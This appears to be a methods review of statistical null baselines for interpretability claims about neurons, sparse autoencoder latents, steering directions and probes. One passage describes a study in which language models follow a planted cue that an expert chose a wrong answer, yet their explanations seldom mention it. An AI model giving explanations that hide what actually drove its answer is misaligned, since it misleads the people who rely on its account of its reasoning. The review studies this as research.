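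Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The patterns for random directions also covered as many of the ten sentences as those for neurons, about 6.9 against 6.8. Across the four sources, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

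A clear theme among a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that the neuron was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the themes mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Sentences from the four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so each source has different sentences at the far end. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, who differed widely in how many they found.

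Some directions kept their meaning across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single source, this should happen by chance for 1.7% of pairs of neurons and words. It happened for 23–30% of pairs in any single source and for 1.9% in all four, which is far more than chance would produce in four sources at once. Still, most of the regularities in any one source were absent from at least one of the others. Hutzler's point about tasks applies here, since an inference from neuron 221 to song lyrics may be quite reliable among Quora questions.

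### Latents for reasoning

More recent studies use sparse autoencoders to make the same kind of inference about more complex concepts. Several have looked for "reasoning" latents by checking which latents are more active when a model works through a problem step by step than on other text. But step-by-step text also contains many words like "wait" and "let's", so a latent that detects those words would also be more active on it.

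Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this kind of inference on sparse autoencoder latents. They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from each of two collections of worked reasoning, and another 1,000 of the same length from general web text. For each latent they computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between its average peak activations on the two kinds of text, divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the highest *d*. The average *d* among those 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across their main set of models and layers, which is medium to large by the usual convention.

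Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted a few into the web text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens along with some of the words that usually come before them. If a latent responds to reasoning, adding a few stray words to a passage that contains no reasoning should have little effect on its activation. They classified each latent by the version that raised its activation most.

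In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, 45% to 90% of the latents responded at least weakly (*d* ≥ 0.2 and statistically significant), and 23% to 66% had a large response (*d* ≥ 0.8). But in Gemma 2, an older Google model, at most 8% had a large response. In the larger Gemma 3 model, at the layer where the fewest latents responded, inserting tokens still raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that real reasoning text produced. The median rose less, from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

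These figures measure the change from the same passages without the insertions. Any three odd words might affect a latent's activation, so inserting random tokens would be a stricter baseline and would show how much of the rise depends on the particular words.

For the latents that barely responded to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. The model generated a hypothesis about what each latent detects, wrote passages that fit this hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and reworded reasoning passages without changing their meaning. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 latents examined in the main combinations or the 117 examined in three further models counted as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down"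 or to formal academic phrasing.

This second test is very strict, because a determined search will find false positives for almost any latent, including one that is right 95% of the time. It therefore refutes the claim that a latent is active only on reasoning, but it doesn't estimate how often an active latent indicates reasoning in ordinary text. The token insertions are better evidence about the labels, because people write "let's break down" in all sorts of text. A latent that detects the phrase will have few false positives if the phrase is rare in the non-reasoning text used for comparison, and many more if it is common there.

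Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect latents of this kind. Suppose every reasoning passage adds 1 unit along a cue direction, for a word like "wait", and another unit of variation spread evenly over 100 other directions, for all the ways of phrasing an argument. Each of those 100 directions then has a standard deviation of only 0.1. In an idealised autoencoder, the penalty on activity subtracts a fixed amount from every latent, say 0.3, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue is reduced to 0.7, but each of the other directions exceeds 0.3 in size only about three times in 1,000. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues accept that a network may spread its information about reasoning over many latents, which a test of single latents would miss.

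### Why a small p-value doesn't help

The p-value for an association between a latent and a concept comes from testing the hypothesis that the latent is equally active with and without the concept, meaning that the Bayes factor is exactly 1. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the Bayes factor is large or measure how common the concept is.

For example, a standard chi-squared test on the four counts in Poldrack's table gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the Bayes factor is only 2.3. The p-value assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true because many come from the same papers. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the p-value would be even smaller, but the posterior would still be 0.69.

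Studies of language models can use samples so large that even very weak associations are statistically significant. Suppose a latent is active on 3% of 20,000 texts about the sea and on 2% of 20,000 others. The p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, small enough to remain significant after a strict correction for searching 10,000 latents. But if one text in 1,000 is about the sea, finding this latent active raises the probability that a text is about the sea only from 0.1% to 0.15%.

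A small p-value also does not distinguish a concept from the words that usually come with it. In one model and layer, Ma and colleagues repeated their selection with two other ranking measures, keeping only latents whose activations differed between reasoning and web text with p ≤ 0.01 after correction for the number of latents. Each measure selected 100 latents, of which 95 for one measure and 96 for the other still responded to a few inserted tokens.

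## How to build a null distribution for a direction

Most of the tests so far had the same null hypothesis, that the concept labels are unrelated to the activations. A more informative null removes the concept but keeps other possible causes of the result, such as the uneven spread of activations or the words in the text. If the real direction scores higher than the null draws, those causes are not enough to explain its score.

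The table compares ten ways to build one null draw. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes their spread in every direction, and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two activations in pair *i*. N(0, Σ) is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and I is the identity matrix, which represents equal spread in all directions. The last column refers to the four claims of readout, activity, control and use.

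| Null | How to make one draw | Keeps | Destroys | Claims it can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic random direction | Draw *z* from N(0, I) and rescale it to length one | Length | Any relation to the activations | Readout, control, use |
| Covariance-matched random direction | Draw *z* from N(0, Σ) and rescale it | The spread of activations in each direction | Any link to the concept beyond that spread | Readout, control, use |
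| Principal-subspace random direction | Draw a random direction within the *k* directions of greatest spread | Those *k* directions | Their relative sizes, and everything outside them | Readout, control, use |
| Label-shuffled direction | Permute the labels and repeat the whole procedure | Activations, group sizes, method | The link between labels and activations | All four |
| Sign-randomised direction | Add up ±*dᵢ* with random signs and rescale | The pairs and the method | Any consistent difference within pairs | Readout, control, use |
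| Random rotation | Multiply every activation by one random rotation matrix *R* | Lengths, angles and distances | Alignment with individual neurons | Readout and activity, for single neurons |
| Re-initialised network | Randomise all weights and repeat the procedure | Architecture and input text | Everything learned | Readout, activity |
| Re-initialised network with trained embeddings | Randomise all weights except the token embeddings | The above, plus learned word vectors | What the trained layers add | Readout, activity |
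| Partly trained checkpoint | Load weights saved earlier in training and repeat | What the network had learned by then | Later learning | Readout, activity; control and use if the model can already do the task |
| Matched real features | Pick another latent with similar frequency and norm, and run the same test on it | Activity level, scale, being a learned feature | The particular concept | Activity, control, use |

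Using several nulls requires more draws. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering direction with isotropic, principal-subspace and sign-randomised directions, and corrected for running three tests. With 100 draws per null, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 3/101, or about 0.03. The threshold was 0.01, so they used 320 draws.

### Random directions and the shape of the activations

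An isotropic random direction matches the real one only in length. If the real direction has a larger effect than random ones, length alone does not explain the effect. This check is useful because a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model, but it is a weak test because real activations are far from isotropic.

Suppose activations have only two entries. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and reflects the length of the text, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst wants a direction for sarcasm, which in this network is unrelated to either entry. She subtracts the mean activation of the other texts from that of the sarcastic ones. The two means differ only by chance, but chance differences are about ten times as large in the first entry as in the second. Her direction will therefore probably lie close to the first axis, say 3 degrees away.

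She then removes this direction from every activation. This typically changes an activation by 9.99 units, close to the maximum for any direction, and it changes the output a lot because the model uses text length. An isotropic direction would cause a larger change only if it lay within 3 degrees of the first axis, which happens 3/90 of the time, so she reports p = 0.033. If she had drawn covariance-matched directions instead, 31% would have been within 3 degrees of the axis, giving p = 0.31.

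False positives like hers are common with the isotropic test. Any direction within 4.5 degrees of the long axis passes at the 0.05 level, and 42% of directions computed from meaningless labels lie that close, so the false positive rate is 42% instead of 5%.

More dimensions make the mismatch worse. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, where one has a standard deviation of 64 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of scores on an isotropic direction averages about 2, because the direction is nearly perpendicular to the high-variance axis. The variance on a covariance-matched direction averages about 1,400.

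A researcher can draw a covariance-matched random direction without computing the 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix. They subtract the mean from each activation, multiply each result by its own random normal number, and add up the products. The sum has the same covariance as the activations, apart from a scale factor that disappears when the sum is rescaled to length one.

This null can also be too hard to beat. Suppose sarcasm did have a direction, along the short axis. Removing it would change activations by about 1 unit, while removing a typical covariance-matched direction would change them by nearly 10 and disrupt everything that depends on text length. The sarcasm direction would fail to beat the null even if the model used it only for sarcasm. A covariance-matched null therefore works better with a measure specific to the concept, such as the change in sarcastic replies, than with one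 that counts any change in output.

Drawing directions from a principal subspace is a cruder way to account for the shape of the activation distribution. Luo and colleagues drew theirs from the subspace spanned by the eight directions in which activations varied most. This null weights all eight equally and excludes the rest of the space, so the result can depend on how many directions are included.

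### Shuffled labels and flipped signs

For a difference in means, shuffling the labels gives nearly the same null as matching the covariance. The shuffled direction is the mean of one random group of texts minus the mean of the remaining texts. With group sizes *n₁* and *n₀*, its covariance is approximately

(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₀*) Σ

and rescaling the direction to length one removes the factor in front. The analyst studying sarcasm could have got p = 0.31 simply by shuffling her labels and subtracting the means again.

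Covariance-matched random directions and shuffled labels give very different nulls for a probe. For Gaussian classes whose means differ by *w*, the best probe weights are Σ⁻¹*w*. If *w* comes from shuffled labels and has a covariance proportional to Σ, the weights have a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹. They therefore point mostly along the axes where activations vary least, where covariance-matched directions seldom point. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which weakens this effect, but covariance-matched directions are still a poor comparison for a probe's weights. Training new probes on shuffled labels is safer.

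When the texts come in pairs, a researcher can keep each pair together and flip a coin to decide which member counts as having the concept. Luo and colleagues write the resulting direction as

*v* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *εᵢdᵢ*

where the sum runs over the *n* pairs and each *εᵢ* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of *v* over all coin flips is zero, although individual draws can still point in much the same direction as the original.

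In some tests, Luo and colleagues used balanced signs, with exactly eight pluses and eight minuses in every block of 16 pairs. Any part of *dᵢ* that is the same in every pair then cancels exactly, which makes the null directions less like the real one. But the real arrangement, with a plus for every pair, is not balanced, so the usual argument for the p-value formula, that under the null hypothesis the observed value is one more draw, no longer applies.

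### Exchangeability

Shuffling labels gives a valid p-value only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis, every relabelling used to build the null distribution is as likely as the real labelling. Three common features of text datasets violate exchangeability when the researcher shuffles labels across individual texts.

With paired texts, shuffling labels freely across all the texts usually makes the null too wide. Suppose there are 50 pairs, each a sentence and its sarcastic rewrite. A sentence's score on some direction is the sum of a topic part, which both members of the pair share (standard deviation 3), and a part of its own (standard deviation 1). Subtracting within pairs cancels the topic part, so the average difference has a standard error of 0.2. Free shuffling splits up the pairs, so the topic parts no longer cancel and the null has a standard deviation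 of 0.63. A real difference of 0.6 is three standard errors from zero, but it is less than one standard deviation from zero under this null. Swapping labels only within pairs avoids the problem because the topic parts still cancel.

Clustered texts have the opposite effect. Suppose a researcher takes 20 sentences from each of 20 novels, ten of which are set at sea, and differences between novels account for a fifth of the variance in scores. Sentences from one novel share its style and characters, so the 400 sentences provide less evidence than 400 independent ones would. If the total variance is 1, the difference between the two groups has a true standard error of 0.22. Shuffling sentences gives a null with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 37% of the time. The researcher should shuffle whole novels instead. With six novels, three of each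 kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p cannot be below 0.05.

When the same items appear in many prompts, shuffling labels prompt by prompt can make the null accuracy too low. Suppose that a probe for "coastal city" uses 40 city names in 25 sentence templates each, with half of the 1,000 prompts for training and half for testing. Almost every city will appear in both halves, so the probe can learn the cities one by one and get high test accuracy even if the cities were labeled at random. Shuffling by prompt hides this because it gives the same city conflicting labels, which brings the null accuracy down to 50%. Shuffling by city gives all of a city's prompts the same label, so the null accuracy includes whatever the probe gains by memorizing cities. Control tasks, a standard check on probes, use consistent random labels of this kind. Testing on cities that were not in the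 training set is better still.

Luo and colleagues also checked how much their conclusions depended on the coin flips being fair. The flips wouldn't be fair if, for example, the texts with the concept were also longer. Three of the four steering directions in one experiment beat all their nulls when the two orientations of a pair were equally likely. None of these three results held up in a conservative calculation that allowed odds of up to 1.1 to 1.

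### Two nulls in one experiment

The choice between these nulls can change a study's conclusion. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, put covariance-matched and label-shuffled directions through the same pipeline. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned it. The experiment tested whether the models still use the cue internally when they generate their explanations.

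Eftekharizadeh ran every question twice, with the expert naming a different wrong option each time, and modelled the difference between the two activations as

*dᵢ* = *β*(second option) − *β*(first option) + noise

where *β* is one vector per option letter. Fitting the vectors on four-fifths of the questions gave a direction for each question in the remaining fifth. In the model Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted vectors explained 95% of the variation in *dᵢ* on those held-out questions.

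Eftekharizadeh then removed the direction from the activation at the end of the question and measured how far the probabilities for the first word of the explanation moved towards those that the other cue would have produced. They moved 0.28% of the way. Covariance-matched directions moved them slightly the other way on average. For the label-shuffled null, Eftekharizadeh permuted the option letters separately for each training question and fitted the vectors again. These directions produced 61–76% of the real direction's effect. The real direction therefore failed the test, because a rule fixed in advance required the top of the confidence interval for the null's share to be below 50%.

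Whether the direction passes depends on the decision rule as well as the null. Eftekharizadeh drew each null three times. The real effect was significantly larger than the covariance-matched null's in all three draws and the shuffled null's in two. Under the 50% rule, the direction failed against the shuffled null in all three draws and against the covariance-matched null in two. The nulls therefore differ less sharply than the paper suggests when it says that a null matched only on geometry would not have rejected the result. Three draws are also too few for an ordinary p-value, which could not be lower than 1/4.

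Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the shuffled data differ from the real data in structure. If each option is a point and each question is a line joining the two options that its cues named, the real questions form a sparse network, while the shuffled ones join three to four times as many distinct pairs. The shuffled network was fully connected in all 3,000 simulated cases, so the fit could always estimate the direction it needed and the null wasn't at a disadvantage. But the shuffle changes which options are joined as well as the labels. Using one permutation for all the questions would preserve the network, but the fit would then return the same vectors under different letters, so each null direction would be the real direction for some other pair of options.

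Another reason to be careful with the 61–76% is that the fitted direction is a weighted sum of the differences *dᵢ* however one shuffles the letters, and 95% of the variation in those differences comes from the options. The null therefore removes information about which option the expert named, but largely keeps the kind of change that naming a different option makes, so some of the null's effect may come from the cue. The result is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to one pair of options, but weaker evidence that the explanation doesn't use the cue.

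The study also shows that two directions of equal length can make edits of very different sizes. Removing a direction changes an activation by the activation's score on that direction, and scores vary. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edits for the shuffled directions were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those for the real one, close enough for a fair comparison, but the edits for the covariance-matched directions were about 1.9 times as large. A related test on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, replaced the score with the one from the other cue instead of removing it. The real direction met every criterion, but its edits were about three times as large as those of the shuffled null and twelve times as large as those of the covariance-matched null, so the size of the edits may fully explain the result. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling each direction until it changes the model's output on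 unrelated prompts by the same amount.

### Rotating the activations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random rotation in its list of cheap nulls. For most claims about directions, however, rotation can't test anything, because it leaves the result exactly as it was. An L2-regularised linear probe chooses its weights *w* and offset *b* to minimise

Σᵢ loss(*yᵢ*, *w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) + λ‖*w*‖²

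where *yᵢ* is the label of text *i*, *xᵢ* is its activation, and λ sets the penalty on the squared length of *w*. Now replace every *xᵢ* with *Rxᵢ*, where *R* is a rotation. The weights *Rw* give the same predictions as before, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their inner product:

(*Rw*)·(*Rxᵢ*) = *w*·*xᵢ*

The rotated weights also have the same length as *w*, so the penalty is the same. Every set of weights for the original activations therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones with the same total loss, and the counterpart of the best set is the best set for the rotated activations. The rotated probe also makes identical predictions on new texts. If a researcher used rotation as the null, all B draws would equal the observed accuracy and p would be 1, however well the activations encoded the concept.

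The same holds for a difference in means, which rotates with the activations. It also holds for the usual training objective of a sparse autoencoder, because the penalty applies to the latents, not to the individual entries of the activation.

Rotation does matter when the method treats neurons, the individual entries of the activation, differently from other directions. For example, an L1 penalty on a probe adds up the absolute values of its weights. If a concept depends on a single neuron, the weights might be (1, 0), with a penalty of 1. After a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41, though their length is still 1. Rescaling each neuron to the same variance before training also makes the result depend on rotation.

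The right use of rotation is to test claims about individual neurons. Someone who reports that the best of 768 neurons detects song lyrics with 90% accuracy can rotate the activations, find the best of the 768 new entries, and repeat. If the new entries usually do as well, the neurons aren't special, even though the activations contain information about lyrics. Bolukbasi and colleagues made essentially this comparison in BERT and found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons.

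### Untrained and partly trained networks

To test whether training produced the result, a researcher has to replace the trained weights with random ones, run the same texts through the network and repeat the whole analysis, preferably with many sets of random weights.

Randomizing the token embeddings as well as the layers makes a large difference. These embeddings are the vectors that the network looks up for each token before its first layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment that kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers. A linear regression predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The R² (the share of variance explained) was about 0.45 from the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after they had passed through the random layers. A direction for location could therefore do far better than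 guessing without any contribution from the trained layers.

The drop from 0.45 to 0.38 also shows a weakness of this null. Random layers scramble information, so a trained network that passed its embeddings along unchanged would beat them. Anyone claiming that the trained layers compute location should also compare them with the embeddings.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the best-known case for randomising weights. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights block by block, from the output down to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps for the random network as for the trained one. These maps also closely resembled the output of an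 edge detector, which uses no network. They looked convincing because they outlined the object, but they could not have shown what the classifier had learned. The simple gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, passed the test because its maps changed substantially.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues permuted the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the permuted labels. These are the labels the network learns from, not the ones a researcher uses to find a direction. The null is stronger because the network is trained but cannot have learned the real categories. For a large language model, this test would require repeating the entire training run.

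In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues accepted that an explanation should change when the weights do, but objected to ranking methods by how much it changes. A method that produces pure noise scores very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. In another common test, researchers cover the regions that a map marks as most important and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test.

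Binder and colleagues also showed that a partly randomised network may not have changed much. Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When they randomised one layer near the top of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should also have stayed similar. Even without skip connections, parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers tend to dominate the output, whatever the weights in the layers above. They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation has an effect, but can't rank the methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a version in which each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

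The same objections apply to directions. Language models have skip connections around every block, so randomising one block leaves much of each activation intact. A direction that still works afterwards may not depend on that block. Randomising every block avoids this problem but produces an unusable network whose activations differ in size and distribution. A probe may do worse on it for reasons unrelated to the concept. Training also improves many things at once, so beating a random network doesn't show that a direction encodes honesty rather than formality, for example.

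A direction that works equally well in an untrained network is no evidence that the trained network learned the concept, so failing this comparison is more informative than passing it. The comparison is mostly limited to readout and activity, because an untrained language model has no sensible behaviour to control.

Partly trained checkpoints are a more realistic comparison. Early in training, a model may have learned which words are common and which tend to occur together, but little else. If a direction for honesty separates true statements from false ones as well at that stage as it does at the end of training, it probably relies on simple word statistics. A single checkpoint gives one value, not a distribution, so it can't provide a p-value by itself, but it can help show when in training the result appeared.

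### Other features of the same network

A latent can beat random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained network even if many other latents would too. To check for this, a researcher can run the same experiment on other latents from the same sparse autoencoder that are active about as often and have a similar typical norm when active.

Frequency matters because active latents fit almost any label some of the time. Consider texts of 100 tokens about the sea, and two latents that have nothing to do with the sea and are active on tokens at random. One that is active on 5% of tokens will be active somewhere in 99% of the texts, while one that is active on 0.1% of tokens will be active in only about 10%. Comparing a frequent latent with rare ones would make its recall look remarkable. Norm matters for ablation, since removing a latent with larger activations changes the network more. (A separate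 null freezes the autoencoder's dictionary at random values to test whether learning the dictionary mattered.)

Eftekharizadeh applied this idea to larger parts of a network. In early work with a different cue, 24 of the network's 476 components accounted for 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random sets matched on layer and type. When Eftekharizadeh measured the effect over the whole sequence of tokens instead of at a single position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one randomly chosen component reproduced 104% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh argues that the random sets should also match on general importance, which these did not, because some components affect everything the model writes.

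Unlike random directions, matched latents have meanings of their own. Some may respond to ships or beaches, so a latent for the sea may not score higher than them on texts about the sea. That result would be evidence against the latent being specific to the sea, but not against it carrying information about the sea.

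## Evidence from probes and concept activation vectors

The usual evidence that a direction encodes a concept is that a probe predicts the concept's labels better than guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline because a probe can do much better just by recognising individual words. As stricter baselines, researchers have trained the same probe on a meaningless task and run the same task on an untrained network.

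### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. The probe was 97.2% accurate. But many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell words apart can score highly without any other information about grammar.

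Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much accuracy a probe could gain by memorizing a tag for each word. They assigned every distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, choosing common tags more often. If they gave "cat" the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by identifying each word from its activation and remembering the word's random tag. For words that did not appear in the training text, it can only guess. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

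| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units, a small neural network, was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and made memorising much harder. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, made the 1,000-unit probe slightly less selective.

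In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The control version ignored grammar and randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer can rely more on word identity because it is easier to extract there.

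A control accuracy of 71.2% shows that a linear probe could have memorised many words, but it doesn't show that the probe for real tags did so. Selectivity isn't a significance test, because it compares accuracy on the real tags with a single control accuracy rather than a null distribution.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged an assumption behind control tasks, that activations cannot contain random labels and so only the probe can have learned them. With a prompt to the model in place of a separate classifier, accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below accuracy on real tags. Judged by control tasks, prompting would be the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The criticism of the assumption is right, since an activation that identifies a word contains all the information needed to look up its random tag. Control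 accuracy is still useful as a measure of how accurate a particular probe can be using word identity alone.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorised labels take many bits even when the probe gets them right. According to the paper, this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

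More recent studies adapt the control to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position one random label. Another, the within-position control, shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). All 50 main probes beat the within-position control, by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

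*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole label sequences between inputs, using ten permutations. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes stayed at about 24% accuracy, while the real probes reached 100%. Ten permutations can't give a p-value below 1/11, but that limit hardly matters with a gap this large.

### The same probe on an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues changed the network instead of the task. Their introductory example was the randomised BERT that seemed to track sentiment. They averaged the activations over each sentence, then used the principal components of each layer (the directions of greatest spread). They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they did not expect the correlations to survive a correction. A probe on the same random network also did better than guessing on sentences outside its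 training set.

Their main experiments used a proper null distribution. For sentiment, they trained linear probes on each layer of trained BERT and of 100 random re-initialisations of BERT, using 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained network were much more accurate than chance, but none was significantly more accurate than probes on the untrained networks. The significance threshold was 0.05, so at each layer at least five of the 100 untrained networks matched or beat the trained one.

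BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Each probe fitted 768 weights, one per activation entry, to only 900 sentences, and such probes are noisy. BERT's advantage over the untrained networks also tended to grow in later layers, as it would if those layers had learned something that a test of this size couldn't confirm. But in this setup, probe accuracy well above chance was not evidence of learning.

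Méloux and colleagues probed for parts of speech using 500 sentences of news text and one probe per layer. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers beat the 100 untrained networks, and by much less than they beat always choosing the most common tag. A probe does well on an untrained network because it can still tell words apart and learn the usual tag of each common word.

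The third experiment used place names in Pythia-160m to compare the trained layers with 100 sets of random layers on top of the same trained embeddings. It repeated work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had used linear probes to look for a map of the world inside language models. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. This isn't so surprising, because place names differ between languages and regions, so a learned embedding for "San" or "ville" already narrows down the location.

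The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations, so training did add some information about location. But the gap was that many standard deviations mostly because the 100 random networks differed so little from one another. If their R² values had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, a gap of 25 standard deviations would be 0.1 in R².

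### Information already in the words

One objection to untrained baselines is that they discount information the trained network has. If a probe finds a word's part of speech as easily in an untrained layer as in a trained one, the trained layer still contains that information, and later layers could use it.

Méloux and colleagues accept that the layers that failed the test still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already available in the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers. They defend the test on the grounds that a guessing baseline mixes what the model computed with what was already in the input, while the gain over an untrained network separates the two. They add that a task whose answer can't be read linearly from the tokens would make a useful contrast.

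The right baseline depends on the claim. Beating guessing is enough to show that a linear probe can read location from layer 10. But to support the claim that the model has learned a map of the world, the probe has to be more accurate than one fitted to the untrained layers, and preferably than one fitted to the embeddings too.

Training can have a large effect on a representation while barely raising probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Word identity was harder to extract from the trained layer, yet the probe did just as well there, so it probably relied more on other information, such as context.

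Both accuracies are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference. Hewitt and Liang cite an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had less training data. With fewer examples, a probe can't memorise as many words. Comparing trained and untrained networks using small training sets for the probes, or on words the probe has never seen, is therefore a better test than comparing two scores near 97%.

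### Testing with concept activation vectors

Even a probe that beats both baselines shows only that the concept can be read from the network's activations. Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to find out whether a concept affects a network's decisions, for instance whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises a zebra. TCAV starts with a probe that separates striped photographs from random ones. The concept activation vector *v* is the probe's direction, with length one and pointing towards the striped side.

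The next step measures how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a small step along *v*. For a photograph *x*, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

where *f*(*x*) is the activation at the chosen layer and *h* is the zebra score as a function of that activation. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each entry. If *S*(*x*) is positive, moving the activation slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

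The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always pushes the network towards "zebra", a score near 0 means it nearly always pushes the network away from "zebra", and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The best evidence for TCAV came from networks whose reliance on a concept Kim and colleagues could check independently. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs, replaced different shares of the captions with random words, and trained four networks on the resulting images. They then tested how well each network recognised the photographs without captions. TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people also used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to two of the networks, and they were right only 52% of the time.

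Random photographs also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They retrained the probe many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. A concept passed if a two-sided t-test showed that its average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. The test removed at least one implausible result, a high score for "dotted" in zebra photographs at one layer. But as published, it compares the concept's average score with a fixed 0.5, not with the scores of vectors trained on random photographs.

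### What the 500 runs sample

Every run uses the same network, striped photographs and zebra photographs, and only the random photographs change. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes a procedure that splits a pool of random images into separate subsets, one for each run. This makes the subsets independent, but the 500 scores are not independent pieces of evidence about stripes, because they all depend on the same striped photographs.

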